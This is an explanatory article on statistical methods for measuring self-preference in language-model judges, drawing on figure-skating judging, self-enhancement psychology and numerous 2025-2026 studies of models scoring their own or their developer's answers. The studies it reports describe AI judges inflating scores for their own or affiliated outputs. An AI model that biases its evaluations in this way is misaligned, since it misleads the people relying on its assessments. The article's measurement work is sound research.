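Correcting for severity doesn't remove favouritism either. *Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating*, a collection of comments on the disputed 2002 Olympic pairs event, describes a suggestion that officials adjust scores for judges' severity as soon as the scores are in. If every judge scores every skater, this changes every skater's total by the same amount and leaves the order of their averages unchanged. The statistician John Michael Linacre instead calculated a "prejudice pattern" for the 2002 judges, showing who favoured whom.

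In ski jumping, the favouritism is small in absolute terms but large compared with the judges' ordinary disagreements. Science Norway reports an estimate of 0.22 points for judges from one country, while the scores that different judges give the same jump typically vary by 0.3. The favouritism may not affect the medals much, because a compatriot is only one of several judges and jumpers also earn points for distance. Lyngstad and co-authors analysed World Cup seasons between 2006 and 2016 and also found national bias, but too little to matter much for results. Its size differed between countries and hardly changed over the period.

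Zitzewitz found that the other judges on these panels, who are supposed to be the neutral readers, were not neutral. Ski-jumping judges compensated for a colleague's bias by marking the favoured athlete down. If a judge adds 0.20 for a compatriot and each colleague takes off 0.05, the gap between them is 0.25, which overstates the judge's favouritism. Figure-skating judges appeared to form blocs, so colleagues sometimes raised the favoured skater's marks too. If the judge adds 0.20 and each colleague adds 0.10, the gap is only 0.10, which understates the favouritism.

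Figure skating later stopped publishing which judge gave which score, so researchers could no longer compare judges on the same performance. In a later paper, Zitzewitz points out that the bias can still be partly measured, because skaters with a compatriot on the panel get higher scores than skaters without one. This difference reflects the behaviour of the whole panel, including bloc judging and compensation by other judges, so it is closer to the bias's effect on the result but less informative about any single judge.

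### People who rate themselves

Psychologists have long used two definitions of self-enhancement, or having an inflated self-image. The definitions follow the same two directions of pairing, comparing how people rate themselves either with how they rate others or with how others rate them.

In 2004, the psychologist Virginia Kwan and her colleagues argued that each definition mixes self-enhancement with something else. Someone will look vain by the first definition if they really are more capable than the rest of the group, and by the second if they think highly of everybody. Kwan and her colleagues proposed using groups in which everyone rates everyone, including themselves, to split a self-rating into a perceiver effect, a target effect and a unique part. Only the unique part, which remains after the other two are removed, counts as self-enhancement.

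Take a group whose average rating is 5. Anna gives the others an average of 6, so her perceiver effect is +1. The others give her an average of 6, so her target effect is also +1. Adding both effects to the group average gives a predicted self-rating of 7. If she rates herself 8, both older definitions give a self-enhancement of 2, while the unique part is only 8 minus 7, or 1.

The perceiver effect here comes from Anna's ratings of other people, not her rating of herself. This exclusion matters for model judges too, because if an analyst estimates a judge's leniency from all its scores, including those for its own papers, some of its self-preference will count as leniency. The problem is worse in smaller groups, and with only two models it becomes the ambiguity between A and B.

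When several models all score each other, a regression can estimate self-preference, as Kwan's subtraction does. The regression includes a severity term for each judge, a quality term for each author, and one coefficient for scores where judge and author are the same. If every model judges every author equally often, that coefficient equals the average score models give themselves minus the average score they give each other. Severity and quality cancel because both averages weight all judges equally and all authors equally. For two models, the coefficient is half the two-by-two contrast.

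Estimating self-preference with a single coefficient means assuming that all judges favour themselves equally. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fitted a regression of this kind to ten judges, two of which barely distinguished between the items they scored. When the analysis let self-preference vary from judge to judge, the estimated averages stayed the same but their uncertainty grew, and average self-preference was no longer significant on any scoring dimension. Individual judges might still favour themselves, but results from ten judges that differ so much can't establish that models in general do.

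### When the parts do not add up

A lenient judge can't add the same number of points to every paper when some scores are already near the top of the scale, so the contrast can show self-preference where none exists.

Suppose the scale ends at 10 and judge A is 1.5 points more lenient than judge B. By B's standard, A's papers are worth 7 and B's are worth 9.5. Neither judge favours anyone. B gives A's papers 7 and its own 9.5. A gives its own papers 8.5 and would like to give B's papers 11, but the scale allows only 10:

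| | A's papers | B's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.5 | 10 |
| Judge B | 7 | 9.5 |

The contrast is 8.5 + 9.5 − 10 − 7 = 1.0, the same as in the earlier example. All of it comes from the ceiling, which took one point off B's papers. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain.

The ceiling can also hide real self-preference. If A, the lenient judge, had written the better papers, the ceiling would have taken the lost point off A's score for its own work. The contrast would have been −1.0, as if the judges underrated their own papers, and a self-preference worth 1.0 in the contrast could have gone unnoticed. The direction of the error depends on whether the more lenient judge wrote the weaker or the stronger papers.

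The maximum score of 10 can distort a judge's average even when that average is well below 10, because scores vary between papers. If a judge's intended scores follow a bell curve with an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about a quarter of them are above 10. Lowering those to 10 reduces the average by 0.23, which is as large as some of the effects researchers look for.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for whether chatbots encourage users to become attached to them, gives a real example of how a judge's use of the bottom of a scale can change the measured effects. Two model judges scored the replies, and the main tests subtracted the average score in a control condition from the average in a treatment condition. The first judge's control average was 0.289. The second judge rarely gave a 0, and its control average was 1.207. This higher control average made the second judge's measured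 effects smaller or reversed them. Eight of its 24 comparisons were negative, compared with one of 24 for the first judge. The reversals included both Claude models on all three dimensions, because the first judge had given them the lowest control averages. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (correlation 0.98). *CoMPASS* therefore treats the order as its main finding and the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

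Rounding can create interactions even in the middle of a scale. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to whole steps of a questionnaire, their test raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, rather than the 5% they had set. The other published methods they tried raised at least one false alarm in at least 73% of datasets.

A judge that can't tell good work from bad causes a similar problem. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues collected, Claude scored its own answers 2.53 points higher than Qwen's, while Qwen scored all five models almost alike. The two-by-two contrast is therefore between 2.53 and 2.68, which would be huge if it were all self-preference. But if Claude's answers were 2.5 points better and Qwen's scores didn't reflect the difference, the contrast would be about as large even if neither model favoured its own answers. A longer scale wouldn't help,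 because no ceiling is involved.

### Guarding against effects of the scale

The simplest protection is to use papers whose scores stay away from both ends of the scale. Before the main comparison, an analyst can check how often each judge gives the top and bottom scores, then choose easier or harder tasks or ask for scores on a wider scale. Collecting the scores first and then dropping every paper that got a 10 is risky, because the lenient judge would decide which papers stay, including some it happened to underrate. Choosing papers by a separate measure of quality, such as human scores, is safer.

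Ranks remove differences in how judges use the rating scale. In the ceiling example, both judges rank B's papers above A's, so the false self-preference disappears. Pairwise choices have the same effect if the judge makes them directly. Ranks derived from existing scores work less well, because two excellent papers that both get the top score are tied. Ranks also discard the size of any difference, so they can't show that A gives its own papers an extra half point if the order stays the same.

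Another approach turns each score into a yes or no, such as whether a paper got at least 8, and compares the percentages. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020), which develops a method for survey answers about gun control, points out that each cut-off measures something different, so a scale with ten levels has nine possible results. In the ceiling example, a cut-off of 8 gives a contrast of 100 percentage points, because judge A passes both groups and judge B passes only its own. A cut-off of 9 gives a contrast of zero, because both judges pass only B's papers.

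Ordinal models use all the rating levels at once. They assume that each rater has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale and reports the level it falls into, so a top score of 10 means "at least this good". An analyst can test for self-preference by adding a term for the interaction of rater and author to the many-facet Rasch model.

*Skewed Score* (2025) uses simulated data to show how a regression can estimate a judge's self-bias together with differences between judges and between items. Lee and Lee (2025) review such contrasts for bounded outcomes more broadly in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, and recommend logit models, which work in log-odds, for categorical outcomes. These models can't recover information missing from the judges' scores. If a judge gives all of B's papers a 10, the data put only a lower bound on its opinion of them, and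 any more precise estimate depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

Evaluators can also calculate the contrast on several scales, since its size may depend on the scale even when its direction does not. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for a different comparison, between progress on a benchmark and progress on real data. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the benchmark's easy items and from 57% to 66% on the real ones. The difference between the two gains was 35.6 percentage points, or 1.68 in log-odds, or 0.33 as a share of the remaining errors removed. It was positive on all three scales in all eight runs, but the share of the benchmark gain that did not carry over to real data was about 80% on the first two scales and 60% on the third.

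Some interactions remain under every change of scale. Suppose judge A puts one of its own papers above one of B's, and judge B puts the same two papers in the opposite order. Stretching or compressing either judge's scale can change the distance between the two scores but not their order, so neither a ceiling nor a difference in severity explains the disagreement. In the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, pairs of models disagreed in this way about some of their summaries, though they may have preferred a certain style rather than their own work as such.

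## Comparing an author's own judge with a panel on the same answer

Most studies of self-preference use more than two models, each of which both writes and judges answers. The average scores fit in a square table with a row for each judge and a column for each author, so the diagonal holds the scores that models give their own answers. An analyst can compare a diagonal score with the rest of its row, where the same judge scores other authors. The same-answer comparison uses the rest of the column instead, where other judges score the same answers.

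### What each direction leaves in

Awuni and colleagues worked out what the two comparisons measure when judges choose between pairs of answers. Adding a severity term extends their derivation to absolute scores. Take n models, and set the zero points so that the severity terms s add up to zero across judges, the average qualities q add up to zero across authors, and the interactions g add up to zero in every row and column. Judge f's average score for its own answers is μ + s(f) + q(f) + g(f, f). Because all the qualities add up to zero, the other n − 1 authors have an average quality of −q(f)/(n − 1). The other interactions in the row average −g(f, f)/(n − 1) for the same reason. Subtracting the rest of the row from the diagonal, and then doing the same for the column, gives:

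row difference = n/(n − 1) × [q(f) + g(f, f)]

column difference = n/(n − 1) × [s(f) + g(f, f)]

A model that writes well looks biased toward itself if we compare the score it gives its own answer with the scores it gives other models' answers, which are in the same row. Comparing its score for its own answer with other judges' scores for that answer, down the column, makes a lenient judge look biased too. The factor n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 for four models, appears because the zero points are averages that include model f.

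When a judge scores its own developer's models higher than other models, the difference can be almost entirely due to quality. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and three judges scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave their own developers' models 0.28, 0.36 and 0.18 points more than they gave other models. Burkert and colleagues then subtracted the average of the other two judges' scores from each judge's score for the same translation, and compared the results for the developer's own models with those for other models. This removes the effects of translation quality and judge severity, and the gaps shrank to 0.007, 0.027 and −0.001. The paper acknowledges that the method would also cancel out any preference shared by all three judges.

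Raw row differences can also be negative. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports differences from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. The Qwen model may have underrated its own items, or its items may have been worse.

### Four families judging one another

The four families in Awuni's study were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). The study excluded a fifth family, Falcon, before any preferences were calculated, because its judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time.

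Because every judge has the same amount of support to give, there is no severity term, and the column difference contains only family preference. A judge's average support for the four families always adds up to 2, so the last column of this table follows from the second:

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Column difference | Row difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
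| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The row differences have a correlation of 0.95 with the families' general strength, and the column differences have a correlation of −0.24. All four families show a preference, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

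The preference remained after several checks. Two human annotators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. When Awuni and colleagues added those verdicts to a regression, the coefficient for shared family rose only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Running smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average preference of 0.066, almost the same as before.

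For every answer, Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability the judge assigned to each token. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to their own family's answers as to other families' answers. Adding this measurement to the regression cut the coefficient for shared family from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%, and the remainder was still statistically significant. Good writing may also be easier to predict, so the drop doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the preference.

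The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall, ranging from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for Gemma. Ordinary noise can't produce a rate like Gemma's, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability p, independently each time, picks different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. For a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer shown with probability q, the probability is q² + (1 − q)², and Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

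Averaging the two orders removes this effect, but it also turns every contradictory pair into a tie, which discards any family preference in that pair. Among the consistent pairs, the average preference was 0.211, about three times the main estimate of 0.067. But these pairs include many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's, so 0.211 isn't a corrected version of the main estimate.

### Eight judges of clinical answers

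Unlike Awuni's study, in which judges never saw their own writing, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference directly. It used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from first to eighth without ties.

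The main measure is a same-answer comparison in ranks: the average place that the seven outside judges give an answer, minus the place that its author gives it. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. All eight did so, but by very different amounts:

| Judge | Own answer, places higher than outside judges | Own answer, points higher than outside judges | Competitors it ranked below its own answer |
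|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column is a row comparison, so it depends heavily on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the panel as a whole also preferred them, with an average rank of 1.89. Qwen 3.5 122B seldom ranked its own answers above its competitors' answers, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

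The effect hardly depended on the instructions. When Ansari and colleagues left out the five criteria and asked only for a ranking, on 100 questions, the effect averaged 1.26 places. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured themselves; Qwen 3.8 27B was the exception. When they showed the models' names, on 200 questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The medical specialty also made little difference.

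In a separate experiment, the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and then ranked the transcripts. Self-preference was about half as large there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with conversation length.

Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. Until they do, it is unclear whether a judge that ranks its own answer higher than the panel does is biased or has noticed a merit that the other seven missed. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged it once, so the results don't show how much the answers and judgments would vary on a second run.

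### Strict judges that favour themselves

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra is probably a strict judge that is less strict with its own answers. The score difference includes Terra's general severity, which is large enough here to outweigh its self-preference. Ranks remove severity because every judge assigns the same eight places, so its average rank is always 4.5. The contrast may also come partly from the instructions, which allowed a judge to rank answers in a different order from its scores.

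Absolute scores can give the same information if the analyst also measures the judge's severity on other authors' answers. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship by chatbots, does this with three judges. In Chinese conversations, GPT-5.1 scored systems unrelated to any of the three judges 0.263 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored OpenAI's models 0.016 points higher. Relative to its usual severity, it therefore gave OpenAI's models an advantage of 0.279 points, far more than the 0.016-point difference alone would suggest. The advantage was still 0.263 points after *CompanionBench* excluded GPT-5.1's own conversations, so most of it went to other OpenAI models.

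Removing severity can also reverse a conclusion in the other direction. del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, asked models to plan an asteroid-mining campaign from GTOC 12, a competition in spacecraft trajectory design. Judges checked each draft plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria, one point each. In a test for self-preference, four models scored drafts by all four:

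| Judge | GPT-5's drafts | o3's drafts | Gemini 3 Pro's drafts | Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.75 | 13.19 | 10.83 | 14.00 |
| o3 | 13.06 | 13.88 | 12.67 | 15.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.75 | 20.69 | 14.83 | 19.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.88 | 19.63 | 13.67 | 16.00 |

del Campo and colleagues compared each diagonal score with the rest of its column. They got −0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +2.44 for Gemini 3 Pro, −3.96 for o3 and −5.48 for GPT-5, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was objective enough to be their main judge. But these differences still contain severity. Gemini 3 Pro gave everyone high scores, and GPT-5 gave everyone low ones.

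To remove severity, predict each diagonal score by adding the row average and the column average and subtracting the overall average of 15.21:

| Model | Predicted score for its own drafts | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.21 | 16.00 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.36 | 14.83 | −1.53 |
| o3 | 15.42 | 13.88 | −1.54 |
| GPT-5 | 11.84 | 10.75 | −1.09 |

All four models scored their own drafts lower than expected from each model's overall severity and the drafts' quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked neutral toward its own drafts only because it was about a point more lenient than the average judge. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to favor its own drafts, also because it was lenient in general.

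These figures can't support much more than that. The paper reports ten drafts per model. If we assume that a judge's score for a single draft typically differs from the prediction by 3 points, each difference in the table has a standard error of about 0.7, so none is much more than two standard errors from zero. The drafts may also have been split less evenly among the models than the paper reports. Averages of ten whole-number scores can't have a second decimal, so 13.67 and 20.69 can't come from ten drafts. The printed averages fit 16 drafts each by GPT-5 and o3, six by Gemini 3 Pro and two by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives the same total of 40. With only two drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard error for its difference would double to about 1.4.

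### When the panel has favourites of its own

A same-answer comparison treats the other judges as a neutral reference, even though they usually have their own answers in the contest. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service. Three judges scored the results out of 10, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also contestants.

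Brueckner and colleagues took the gap between a judge's score for itself and its average score for the other models, then subtracted the same gap in the other two judges' scores. This extends the two-by-two contrast to a panel. The result was +0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +0.11 for Grok. But Sol's extra credit for itself also raises the average score that Grok's two peers give the other eight models, which increases Grok's result. That average covers 16 cells, so an extra 0.83 in one of them raises it by 0.05. Sol's self-preference could therefore account for nearly half of Grok's +0.11.

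The same bias decided first place. Sol gave itself 7.90 and Claude Opus 5 only 6.40, while the other two judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. Sol leads Opus 8.04 to 7.61 when all three judges' scores are averaged, but trails 8.11 to 8.22 when Sol's scores are excluded.

Including a model from the author's developer on the panel can cause the opposite error. In Ansari's study, one of the seven outside judges for each answer is such a model, and if it also favours the answer, the comparison understates self-preference. Judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. If both judges from a developer count equally in that average, combining it with the 1.22-place gap suggests that each judge ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges did, and the answer from its developer's other model about 1.2 places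 higher.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each judge only with judges from other families. Five models filled the gaps in 3,800 German medical exam questions, and nine models marked the answers right or wrong. Four of the five answering models marked their own answers right more often than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B did so 4.4 points less often. The study did not subtract each judge's overall severity, so the size of these differences, and perhaps the negative sign for Qwen, may partly reflect general leniency or strictness.

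### How ranks make a neutral judge look biased

Ranks remove differences in severity between judges, but they make the panel's favouritism harder to avoid because an answer can move up only if others move down. In a list of eight, a judge that raises its own answer by k places pushes the other seven down by an average of k/7 places. Self-preferring judges therefore rank a neutral judge's answer too low, and the neutral judge appears to favour itself when it ranks that answer correctly.

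Ansari and colleagues don't adjust for this, but their results allow an estimate of its size. The estimate assumes that Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the smallest effect, is neutral. The other seven effects average 1.35 places, of which about 0.15 comes from those seven judges pushing one another's answers down. Dividing the remaining average lift of 1.20 by seven gives 0.17, the self-preference that a neutral judge would appear to have.

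Qwen's reported effect of 0.32 is larger than this, and the lower bound of its confidence interval is 0.23. But its effect was only 0.16 without the criteria and 0.16 with names shown, about what a neutral judge would get. In the simulated consultations the other judges' lifts were smaller, so a neutral judge would appear to favour itself by 0.08 or 0.09 places. Qwen 3.8 27B got 0.11 in the longest conversations, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 0.10 and 0.04 in the shortest. Ansari and colleagues point out that all 32 estimates for the consultations were positive, but even neutral judges would tend to produce positive estimates.

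The figure of k/7 is an average over the list. An answer loses a place only when a lifted answer passes it, and Qwen 3.8 27B's answers to the clinical questions were already near the bottom, with an average rank of 6.99. They had little room to fall, so the correction for this judge is probably smaller than 0.17. The correction could be larger for answers in the middle of the list, but it can't explain effects of one to three places.

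Pairwise choices have the same limitation, and it matters more with fewer competitors. With four families, a judge that adds k to its own family's support takes k/3 from each of the others. If the Llama judge in Awuni's study were neutral and the other three favoured their own families enough to produce their reported results, the Llama judge would still appear to favour its own family by about 0.021. Its reported value is 0.034, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.060. That interval includes 0.021, so the data don't rule out a neutral Llama judge.

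### Why thousands of answers can't replace judges

The confidence intervals in these studies are narrow because the studies use many questions. Ansari's interval of 1.18 to 1.26 describes how far the average would move if the same eight judges ranked answers to other questions of the same kind, not how far it would move with eight other judges.

For a claim about models in general, the judges are themselves a sample. If J judges each rank N of their own answers, the squared standard error of their average self-preference is approximately:

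τ²/J + σ²/(J × N)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true self-preference between judges, and σ is the noise on a single answer. More answers reduce only the contribution from σ. The eight effects in Ansari's table have a standard deviation of 0.90, almost all of it from real differences between judges, so the standard error of their mean is about 0.90/√8 = 0.32. The 95% interval for the average model then runs from about 0.5 to 2.0 places, nearly 19 times as wide as the published one. Doubling the number of questions would barely change it.

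Even this calculation treats the eight judges as independent, although the two largest effects belong to OpenAI models. Averaging within developers gives 2.58 for OpenAI, 0.96 for Google, 0.81 for Anthropic and 0.53 for Qwen. An interval based on these four numbers runs from about −0.3 to 2.7. All four are positive, which is some evidence that self-preference is common, but its typical size remains very uncertain.

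The intervals in Awuni's study also come from resampling the prompts while keeping the four judges fixed. When Awuni and colleagues dropped the Qwen judge, the average family preference fell from 0.067 to 0.037, below the lower end of the published interval. Smaller studies can't separate the effect of a judge from that of its family. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges had a detailed marking scheme, the scores they gave two models' answers differed by only about 0.01. It used one model from each family, and warns that such a design can't distinguish self-preference from the peculiarities of one model.

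### What happens to a ranking when the judge changes

The choice of judges can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues started with a panel of one judge from each of the four families. Switching to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons. Using only the Qwen judge changed the winner in 22.1%, and using only Gemma changed it in 58.3%, although Gemma's tendency to choose the first answer probably explains much of that.

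Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the effect on a whole ranking and fixed their hypotheses in advance. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for one of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge each pair of answers in both orders. They ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

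Han and Kim used Kendall's correlation to compare each model's ranking of the chatbots with the human voters' ranking. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached 0.89, with only two of the 36 pairs of chatbots in a different order from the voters' ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17, with 15 pairs reversed. The median was 0.67, whereas Han and Kim had predicted that it would be above 0.8.

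Part of the disagreement was related to which company had developed the chatbot. Compared with the human voters, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured chatbots from their own developers. Claude Opus 4 came seventh in the human ranking but fourth in the rankings by Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku and Luna were exceptions. Haiku marked Anthropic's chatbots down, while Luna strongly favoured them and showed no clear preference for OpenAI's.

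When a judge's preferences differed from people's, collecting more verdicts only measured those preferences more precisely. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human favourite and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts reliably identified the human favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs. Sonnet failed to identify it reliably for six pairs at every sample size, Opus for eight and Luna for 16.

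Adding a second company's model helped only when one of the judges was bad. Luna's conclusions were clear on 14 of the 23 pairs and matched the voters' on seven. If Han and Kim accepted only the conclusions that Luna and Haiku shared, seven of eight were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help, because both made the same single mistake. A majority vote of all five judges reached a correlation of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

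The study has some weaknesses. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing results from the Anthropic models, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Each comparison had only one human vote, which records one user's preference rather than which answer was correct. Han and Kim advise collecting a small set of human verdicts for the task at hand and using it to choose the judge, instead of collecting more verdicts from an unchecked judge.

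## What it means to control authorship

Controlling for authorship can mean recording the true author, hiding the author's name, changing the stated author, or rewriting the text. Each procedure keeps something different constant, so analysts use each to answer a different question.

| Control | What stays identical | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the true author | The text and everything else the judge sees | Do judges disagree about an author's papers by more than their severity explains? |
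| Hiding the name | Every word of the paper | How much does seeing the name change the score? |
| Changing the stated author | Every word of the paper | How does the score change when the prompt names a different author? |
| Rewriting the text | At best, the claims and results | How much of the score depends on the wording? |

The two-by-two contrast and the same-answer comparison need only a record of the true author. Hiding the name creates a blind condition, but the judge still reads the author's prose. In the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers about as much when names were hidden as when they were shown.

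### Why the true author can't vary alone

Experimenters can change the stated author of a paper while keeping the text fixed, but they can't do the same with the true author. The argument has four steps:

1. A model judge's score depends on its prompt and on chance. The prompt contains the instructions, the paper, and anything it says about the author.
2. The statement about the author is separate from the paper. An experimenter can replace "written by Claude" with "written by Gemini" and leave every word of the paper alone, so any systematic change in the score is a response to the statement.
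3. The true author is not in the prompt. Who really wrote the paper can affect the score only through the text.
4. Another author would have written another text, which might also be better or worse. One judge's scores for two authors' papers therefore mix quality with any liking for the way one of them writes.

There are therefore only two ways to measure a preference carried by the text. The analyst can keep the text the same and change the rater, or compare different texts that something other than the judge's own scores has shown to be equal in quality.

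Two models sometimes write the same text, such as a one-word answer to a factual question. The true author then varies while the text stays fixed, but the judge receives identical prompts and so has no basis for a preference. Authorship can also be revealed by a file's metadata, or by a conversation in which the judge wrote the answer a few turns earlier. An experimenter can change these clues without changing the paper, just as with a stated author.

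The formula for the parts of a score shows the same thing. Add a term h(r, l) for the way rater r responds to a statement l about the author:

Y = μ + q(p) + s(r) + g(r, a) + h(r, l) + e

If the same judge scores the same paper under statements l₁ and l₂, the average difference is h(r, l₁) − h(r, l₂). Quality and severity cancel, but so does the interaction g(r, a), which contains self-preference. A relabelling experiment therefore can't measure self-preference, however many papers it uses.

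### AI reviewers and disclosed AI use

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* is one such relabelling experiment. It took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires every paper to state how its authors used AI, and replaced only the body of that statement. The statement had up to nine versions, ranging from no AI use, through help with writing, code and research, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, and finally an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models, which gave a rating either directly or after writing a review. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible rating.

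Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference for any reviewer. The average changes lay between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and no confidence interval reached more than 0.21 points below the no-AI version. The statements that gave AI a larger role did lower ratings. The table shows the change from the no-AI version, with the rating given directly first and the rating after a written review second:

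| Reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 / −0.04 | −0.45 / −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 / −0.13 | −0.37 / −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 / −0.03 | −4.12 / −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 / +0.03 | −0.42 / −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 / −0.32 | −0.52 / −0.43 |

Every reviewer penalised the AI author, but only Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the agent. Flash deducted more than four points for an AI author when it answered directly but only half a point when it wrote a review first. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the procedure.

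Small penalties can still change decisions. The study simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one reviewer's ratings, then disclosed an agent's involvement in one accepted paper at a time. For reviewers with a significant penalty, the rejection rate among these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher after disclosure than after a repeat review without it. When the simulation used Jev's probability-weighted average rating instead of its most likely rating, the difference was 77 percentage points. Disclosure lowered that average by only 0.44 rating points, but the average takes many more distinct values than the most likely rating, and many accepted papers were just above the cutoff.

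None of this is self-preference, because any extra credit Sonnet gives to passages that Claude helped write is present in every version of the paper and cancels when versions are compared. Some versions named the agent's model, which allows a two-by-two contrast between stated authors. Answering directly, Haiku rated papers 0.10 points higher when the statement named Claude than when it named Gemini, and Flash rated them 0.07 lower. The contrast is 0.17, or about 0.09 per reviewer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Flash, it is 0.03. Even a large contrast would show that reviewers respond to their own developer's name, not that they prefer their own papers.

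The study used one wording for each level of AI use. The statement about an AI author was the only disclosure of AI use in which the human authors didn't take responsibility for the content, so part of the penalty may be for that lack of responsibility.

### Labels that say "your own"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* examined true and stated authorship separately. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated the task 30 times. They wrote no stories, so the judges had no prose style to recognise. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

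The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Assuming that every judge favours itself by the same amount, the regression estimated self-preference at 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.23. When the analysis allowed judges to differ, the estimate stayed at 0.18 but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes both zero and a moderate effect. The estimated standard deviation of self-preference between judges was 0.41 points, more than twice the average. Without the two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the original regression's estimate fell to 0.003.

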